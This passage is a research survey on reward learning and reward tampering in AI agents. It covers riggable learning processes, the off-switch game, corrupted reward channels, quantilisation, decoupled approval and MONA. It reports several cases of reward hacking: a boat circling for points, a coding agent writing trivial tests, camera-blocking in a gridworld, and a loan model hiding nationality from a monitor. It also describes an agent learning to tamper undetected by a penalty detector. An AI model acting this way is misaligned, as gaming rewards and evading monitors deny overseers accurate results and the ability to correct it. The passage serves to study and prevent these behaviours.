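They illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. A banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker function, and a doctor earns 1 under the doctor function. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The child can't make "banker" more likely, but can still influence the result, because the parents may disagree. If the mother is certain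 to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

An agent with a riggable process may act against every goal it is considering. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Conversely, every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice if its reward functions were relabelled in a certain way.

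Armstrong had stated a similar condition in 2015, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. The first step of Everitt and Hutter's proof shows that the actions their constraint allows also leave this expectation unchanged.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program receives a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to the other side. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the program will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

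Armstrong's 2015 paper already had a stricter condition, which requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact. This condition forbids the switch because, if the coin lands heads, the switch changes the probability that white is the rewarded side from 1 to 0. Armstrong acknowledged that the condition might be too strong to be useful and that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that meets it.

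Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This result also applies to the chess program that loses on purpose, so an uninfluenceable process can still lead to bad behaviour. The counterpart may also have strange reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", for instance, the child's counterpart could be maximising one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but the designer still has to connect the right reward function to the right facts.

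### Basing the goal on what would have happened

One way to make any learning process uninfluenceable is to base it on a hypothetical. An agent that has to maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the number itself. Doing so gains it nothing if it instead has to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move costs 0.1, and an agent that hasn't asked either parent gives both careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent pursues whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The table shows the best results for each agent, with the mother's answer as the standard for the true reward:

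| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to ask for an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because asking would commit it to the less rewarding career. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual agent has an advantage in this comparison because its learning rule also defines the right answer. In practice, someone would have to choose the hypothetical, and the agent would have to predict it correctly.

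*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction if the person wouldn't have made the same correction in the hypothetical case. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid that, people would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean.

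Armstrong's 2015 paper offers another option, which lets people replace an agent's utility function while it runs. When the agent switches from u to v, its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

Suppose the agent expects 5 units of u if it keeps its present goal and 100 units of v after the switch. Its expected score after switching is 100 − 100 + 5 = 5, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing the switch. But such an agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. It might also fail to protect the machinery that updates its values.

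### General utility functions in universal agents

The work on learning processes connects to the study of AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent which learns its reward function acts as if it had a single, fixed function over complete histories:

R(h) = Σ P(reward function | h) × (its score for h)

Wyeth and Hutter proved that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function. Their proof should therefore cover a value learner whose combined function is continuous. It wouldn't show that the learner is safe, because one can't tell from the combined function whether the underlying process is riggable.

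Wyeth and Hutter want the user to be able to specify their agent's utility function, so the agent doesn't learn it from reward and environments need to produce only observations. But a history contains only the agent's actions and observations, so a badly chosen function could still assign high utility to faked observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proves that a function over histories can avoid this if some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function in the proof rewards the agent for following that policy, but a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

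A general utility function also raises the question of what a history is worth if it ends early. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a certain point. One interpretation is that the agent may die there, so the utility function must also cover unfinished histories. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing predictions as complete ignorance, with the agent assuming the worst possible continuation. If utility is a sum of rewards that are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is to receive nothing more. They can differ for other utility functions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that either is always right.

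### Learning from a person who acts alongside the agent

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The assistant treats the person's actions as evidence about it. The idea goes back to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The person has a reason to teach the assistant as well as to do the task, whereas the expert in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may simply be doing the task.

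*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* classes this approach as direct learning, because the agent tries to maximise the true reward function and uses what people do only as evidence about it. If the evidence affects the world only through the agent's actions and doesn't enter the reward itself, among other assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. Even then, the agent might interrogate someone forcefully to learn more about their preferences.

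The agent also needs a correct account of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. In this model, it can't learn that account from data, because it never observes the true reward function. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, but that doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with. Everitt and Hutter's update rule had the same gap, since it had no term for a faulty sensor.

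Uncertainty about the reward can also give an assistant a reason to let people switch it off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises this result from the off-switch game, in which the assistant treats a decision to shut it down as evidence about what the person wants. For example, a household robot might be about to throw away a box of papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them away is worth 1, and a 40% chance that the owner wants to keep them, in which case it is worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot gives the owner a chance to stop it, and the owner never makes mistakes, the owner will stop it only when they want to keep the papers, so waiting is worth 0.6.

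The benefit of waiting depends on the owner's judgement and the robot's uncertainty. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 0.6 − p and acting immediately is worth 0.2, so the robot should act immediately if p is above 0.4. If the robot were 90% sure that the owner wanted the papers gone, that threshold would fall to 0.1. A wrongly confident robot therefore has a reason to bypass the owner when correction is most needed.

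Assistance games are hard to solve because the meaning of an action depends on the person's whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. Choosing a red cup reveals a lot about someone's colour preferences if they are trying to show which cups they like, but nothing if they always take the nearest one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. In its solutions to larger problems, the simulated person taught, and the robot interpreted the actions as teaching. Most earlier experiments had about ten possible reward functions or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

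*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with performance guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies to choose from.

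Their algorithms guarantee that the average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. In the general version, halving the bound on the average shortfall below 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand.

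The guarantees assume that the assistant observes a reward after every round and that the person's preferences, which may change between rounds, don't depend on what the assistant has done. They therefore don't cover an assistant that could persuade its user to want something easier. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

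## Reward channels that report the wrong value

OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a video game in which most people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

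This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as specified without doing what its designers intended. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The reward that taught the bicycle agent to ride in circles had the same fault. Language models also hack rewards. Cursor's coding model, for example, deliberately issued invalid commands.

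In the boat race, the game correctly counted points under its rules, but the rules were a poor description of what OpenAI wanted. When scoring software records a lost chess game as a win, it reports the wrong result even though the scoring rule is correct. The two faults need different repairs, because a second scorekeeper would expose the chess error but would give the boat the same high score.

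### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model both faults in the same way. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent receives an observed reward

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C, like the delusion function in Everitt and Hutter's work, describes how each state distorts the true reward. In the lagoon, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is high. In another example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows 1. This error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out as random noise would.

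They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can keep its regret low in every case. Suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen, where it observes 0, or in the shower, where it observes 1. Two worlds fit these observations:

| | Kitchen | Shower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0 | 1 |
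| True reward if both reports are correct | 0 | 1 |
| True reward if both reports are reversed | 1 | 0 |

A robot that spends 70% of its time in the shower loses 0.3 per step in the first world and 0.7 in the second. Whatever share of time it chooses, it loses at least 0.5 in one of them, and it could limit its loss to 0.5 in both by tossing a coin. More experience doesn't help because both worlds produce the same observations. The general proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the corruption keeps the observed reward the same. So every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent can have.

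Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designers may have made some other states safe. They decided against assuming that true and observed rewards never differ by much, because all their examples violate that assumption.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not prevent large losses of reward. Suppose an agent can go to any of ten rooms and stay there. The rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the rooms are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward will settle in the room that shows 1. If that room's true reward is 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could have on every step it stays there.

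An agent that treats reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After seeing all ten rooms, it will prefer one of them, but in some world that produces the same observations, that room is worth 0.1 and another room is worth 1. With n such rooms, the average regret of both agents can reach 1 − 1/n. This is a serious limit on value learners, because evidence that is already corrupt can mislead them even when they have no incentive to corrupt it themselves.

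### Reports from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the value of showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. With decoupled feedback, it can also receive reports about states it is not in. For example, a supervisor in the kitchen could tell it the value of showering.

The following table assumes that reports are false in at most one of the two places:

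| Feedback | Reports received in the kitchen | Reports received in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both places to be corrupt. If a report from the kitchen valued the shower at 0 and one from the shower valued it at 1, the robot would have a tie, and a report from a third room would break it. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. For example, if up to three states may be corrupt, seven are enough because correct reports will always outnumber false ones. Under these conditions, the average regret of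 an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero over time.

The proof guarantees this in finite time, but the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for a 5 × 5 grid with five actions. The proof uses an agent that moves at random, so one that explores better should need far fewer steps.

The vote works only if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state the report is about. This is plausible for a broken sensor but much less so for a mistaken rule, since any report based on the *CoastRunners* scoring rule would give the lagoon a high value, wherever the agent was.

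Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human values, or careful evaluations by a supervisor in a safe laboratory, could provide enough independent reports. They are less confident about assistance games, where the agent learns from the actions of a person nearby. In their example, the agent always misreads what the person does in one state and concludes that the person likes that state. The person's actions in other states give no evidence about this one, so the agent stays there.

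### Choosing at random among good options

Where no second report is available, an agent can avoid relying too heavily on the highest one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't penalise one.

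In the simplest version, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If k states are on the list and at most q are corrupt, its average true reward is at least

δ(1 − q/k)

This is because the corrupt states are worth at least 0 and the others at least δ. A higher δ raises the value of each honest state but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt choice more likely. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are common: for any δ, at most a share δ of the risky states have a reward below δ. The best threshold is then 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, and the average regret is at most

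1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and at least 32 states meet it. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and its regret is at most 0.06. If 100 states are corrupt, the bound on regret rises to 0.53.

Randomising helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would choose. But an agent that sometimes takes a random action can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state if most actions lead there. A quantiliser that chose among high-scoring policies could have the same problem if those policies all collected their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version therefore chooses among policies that get their reward from different states. Everitt and colleagues consider it impractical because of the data and computation it would need.

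They tested the simple version on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. This table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and softmax chooses that action more often than others. The last column gives the average reward for choosing uniformly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

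| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Uniform choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings, so the observed reward did not reveal the problem. With two or four goals, the quantiliser performed roughly as the theory predicts. With one goal and a high threshold it did much worse, which suggests that the agent tested chose the corrupt tile more often than its definition implies. The averages also hide how much the runs differ. A quantiliser that settles on the corrupt tile stays there, so even with four goals about one run in five would end with almost no true reward.

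A chatbot can similarly write several answers and return the one that a reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as this kind of selection becomes stronger, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the average error in the chosen answer's score grows without limit under best-of-N as candidates are added, but levels off if the choice is randomised. With an error spread of 1 and a randomisation strength of 2, it levels off at 0.5. The drawback is that the chosen answer then outscores an ordinary one only 64% of the time, however many candidates there are. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the choice deterministic and lowers the scores of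 answers that the reward model is uncertain about.

### Which link to cut

Quantilisation leaves the reward channel unchanged but makes the agent optimise the reward less strongly. Other designs remove the agent's incentive to interfere with the channel. The boat in *CoastRunners* did not interfere, since it never changed how the game awards points. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses "tampering" only for cases where the agent improperly influences the reward process itself, and analyses these cases with causal influence diagrams.

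In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even when there is such a chain, the agent may not have a reason to use it.

Designers want an agent's actions to earn reward through their effect on the state of the environment. But the agent may also be able to gain reward by rewriting the reward function or by feeding that function false observations. A self-driving car does the latter when it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

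The paper illustrates the first kind of tampering with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's reward function mistakenly starts out favouring rocks. The agent can walk past the user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change it directly. Each design behaves differently:

| Design | Link it cuts | Best behaviour in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
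| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | None | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both |
| Scores plans by its current reward function and expects later changes to alter its actions | From later reward functions to the score of the plan | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Scores plans by its current reward function and ignores later changes | Also from later reward functions to the actions it plans | Leaves the tiles alone, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
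| Learns the user's intended reward function directly | From the agent's actions to the function that defines its goal | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent has no reason to improve its score by rewriting the function, but it has a reason to protect its present mistake, because a correction would make its future self stop collecting rocks. The third agent plans as though its current goal will last, so it neither seeks nor resists the correction. For the same reason, it won't protect a correct reward function from accidental damage.

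These results assume that certain arrows are missing from the causal diagram. For instance, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

In the paper's example of the other kind of tampering, the agent sticks pictures of diamonds on its own camera. A reward based on the latest image would count the pictures as diamonds. Hibbard's proposal to base reward on the agent's model of the world prevents this error, because an agent that remembers sticking on the pictures would not believe it had collected diamonds.

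None of these designs would fix a bad scoring rule that nobody corrects, so a boat that maximised its current reward function would still circle the lagoon.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a user to rate how good the other would be, taking its later consequences into account. Only the rated action becomes more or less likely as a result. This cuts the link between an action's effect on the feedback channel and the feedback that trains that action.

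Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or to tamper with its ratings. Working deserves a rating of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the user rates the action the agent takes, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the rated action is instead drawn independently of the action taken, the extra 10 appears half the time for either rated action. Ratings then average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

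Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the expected training update if it adds the same amount to every rating. They concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Some actions might raise only their own ratings. If the extra 10 applied only to ratings of tampering, those ratings would average 5 and ratings of work would average 1, so the agent would learn to tamper. But if the agent initially tampered less than 10% of the time, the average rating for tampering would be below 1 and training would make tampering rarer. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that the method can still work when such actions are rare enough.

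The experiment used REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
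| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, sent through a channel the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Each action earned only its own rating, so the agent gained nothing by preparing to tamper later. It still tampered when it happened to pass the blocks, but decoupling reduced this tampering to the level of the agent with secure feedback.

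The penalty failed even though, before training, the detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Training with such a penalty can therefore teach an agent to evade a detector that works on another agent.

All the approval ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, so they were unusually accurate. People giving the same ratings would have to foresee the consequences of actions that the agent never took. The experiments also needed roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

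### More time to interfere

Once an outcome is settled, the agent can't improve it, but it may still be able to change the report. If a chatbot's reward depends on whether a customer keeps a television for thirty days, the chatbot has that long to discourage a return. Accidental errors also become more likely as the delay grows. A fault with a 1% chance of corrupting a record each day will corrupt about 26% of records within thirty days.

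An agent that plans further ahead can also use slower ways of influencing its reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that a longer horizon makes new kinds of influence possible and leaves more time to make up for the reward lost in gaining it. Suppose honest work earns 1 per step, while tampering earns nothing for five steps and 1.5 per step afterwards. Over ten steps, honest work earns 10 and tampering earns 7.5. Over twenty steps, honest work earns 20 and tampering earns 22.5. *REALab* (2020) similarly predicts that a planner will most favor large, lasting changes, such as replacing a rating system with one that always gives the top score.

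Feedback on single actions removes part of this incentive. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) considers an assistant that could make its users easier to please. If users rate their overall satisfaction, making them easier to please raises the assistant's reward. If they rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the rating of the action that caused it. Shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to tamper when tampering raises reward immediately, which is why the agents in REALab still tampered when they passed the blocks.

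### Errors that do no harm

A wrong reward doesn't always make training worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO and raise the probability of outputs that score above average. In the simplest version of their model, the internal score that determines an output's probability changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

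An error in the reported reward has little effect if the output that receives it is very unlikely at the start of training. Unless that output is actually the best one, the error also usually does no harm if the mistaken reward is below the initial average, because training makes the output less likely anyway.

Some reward errors speed up learning. A model might give the best answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0.8. All other answers get −1, so the average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284. The mediocre answer's score rises about 18 times as fast, so that answer can crowd out the best one. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best answer's score then rises at a rate of 0.020, while the mediocre answer's falls.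 Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer is rare enough at first, accurate rewards can delay learning by an arbitrarily long time compared with this error.

They found a similar effect when they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. If the two were about equally easy, either scheme usually worked.

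Shang and colleagues found evidence against the common assumption that a more accurate reward model always trains a better chatbot. They devised an accuracy measure that ignores errors likely to be harmless, and tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 different reward models. The measure usually predicted a language model's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

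The boat's error is still harmful by Shang and colleagues' account, because circling earned more reward than finishing. Their guarantee for unlikely outputs also weakens with longer training, because the maximum probability an output can have at the start shrinks exponentially with training time. The theory covers a single prompt with a reward for each complete answer, and they leave longer tasks with several steps to future work. Their advice against partial credit has an exception. Other researchers have found that a model that almost never produces a fully correct answer can learn more by starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later.

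## Replacing the late outcome with an overseer's approval

An agent can learn to block a camera now in order to score later, because training credits the early step with the later reward. In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose to stop passing that credit back. Their method optimises each step alone, and the reward for a step includes an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model.

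The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where the hack takes at least two steps and neither is enough alone. It doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering a user for a good rating, because that takes only one step. Its main advantage is that it works even when the overseer doesn't recognise a hack, as long as the preparation for the hack looks slightly worse to the overseer than honest work.

### The terms that carry a reward back

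In state s at time t, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …]

Every term after the first is a reward for a later step, and these terms carry a late reward back to the action at time t. MONA deletes them and adds the overseer's approval:

E[Rₜ₊₁ + A(s, a)]

A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Setting γ to 0 would also remove the later rewards, but a chess program trained that way would learn nothing from any move before the last. A coach could instead give the queen sacrifice an approval score of 0.6 and the retreat 0.1 immediately, and the program would learn to sacrifice without waiting for the result.

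Approval is a judgement of value, but MONA avoids the failure in the stepping stone example because it never adds approval up over time. Staying on the stepping stone leads to a state worth 97.06 and moving on leads to one worth 99.03, so the agent moves on.

The change to the training software is small. The researchers let the agent finish an episode, cut the record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

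### An agent that writes its own tests

In the coding experiment, the agent is a language model that reads a short programming problem. In the first step it writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return, and in the second it writes the program. Another model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of those tests it passes. This setup imitates tasks where people can assess only part of the work and rely on the agent to evaluate the rest.

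The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the agent can write ten varied tests, of which its program would pass seven, or repeat one trivial test ten times and pass them all. The rater gives the varied tests 1 and the repeated test 0.9. Leaving out rewards for format and brevity, and with no discounting, the first step earns the following credit:

| First step | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
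| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied tests | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One trivial test, repeated | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial test because it makes the next step easy. MONA ignores the next step, so the rater's slight preference decides.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same rewards. The model already solved such problems too well for training to improve it, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically repeated one trivial test. On one sorting problem, every test an ordinary agent wrote used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents switched to programs that returned a constant.

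The ordinary agents finished with higher training rewards, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training. A developer who saw only the training rewards would have picked the wrong method.

In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, which are correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the rater gave fuller tests somewhat higher scores, regardless of its scoring rules. The rater's prompt did describe the final score as the overall quality and effectiveness of the tests. The researchers never tried a rater that scored only correctness.

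MONA removed the large reward for trivial tests, but something else had to make the agent prefer good ones. Lindner considers the rater a reasonable model of a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds it odd to see the same test ten times. That seems fair, though it makes the result depend on overseers having some sense of what good preparation looks like.

### Two boxes and a camera

The gridworld experiment, called Camera Dropbox, gives an agent up to 50 steps on a 4 × 4 grid to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both in. Before step penalties, this earns an observed reward of 2 but a true reward of 0, because the true reward adds 1 for the first box and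 subtracts 1 for the second.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for agents trained with PPO from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The average rewards in this table follow from those rates if every hack scores with both boxes, again ignoring the penalty for steps:

| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
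| Episodes with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed episodes | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Average observed reward | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment that uses no neural network, but did not rerun the full PPO training. The figures therefore confirm what the original data contain but are not an independent replication.

MONA could also undo a hack that an agent had already learned. When Farquhar and colleagues used it to train an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained one. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

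The overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good, because its approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task perfectly and as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera. If blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could optimise over more steps before it began to hack. In a real task, nobody would know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

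### Earlier comparisons in mathematics

Researchers had compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers before, but mostly to improve performance in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato and others at DeepMind, made the comparison on grade-school problems in 2022. The two kinds of feedback produced similar rates of wrong final answers, and feedback on answers needed fewer labels. But getting correct steps as well as correct answers required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers, down from 14.0% for the best earlier result.

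In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage on harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a reward model on them to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

Both papers varied what the feedback was about, whereas MONA varies a separate factor, how far training carries it back to earlier steps. In the coding experiment, the ordinary agent also received a reward for its tests on the first step, but it still learned to write trivial tests because the program's reward flowed back to that step. Feedback on individual steps is therefore not enough to prevent multi-step hacking. The term "process supervision" obscures this distinction because it has had two meanings. According to Lindner,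 some people once used it to mean what MONA does, but it now usually means rewarding individual steps and still optimising their sum.

The comparison has become less clear-cut since 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey that algorithms that train only on outcomes, such as GRPO, may already provide some step-level feedback implicitly. If so, there is less reason to pay people to label steps to raise accuracy. This doesn't weaken the case for MONA, because an algorithm that finds the steps leading to a high score will also find those that prepare a hack.

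### Approval must not depend on the result

A third experiment shows how easily an overseer can reintroduce the hacking. A model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. They wanted a model that ignores nationality, so a monitor penalises any mention of it in the summary. A model that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

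MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training scored well above it, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh applicants, who were always accepted. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

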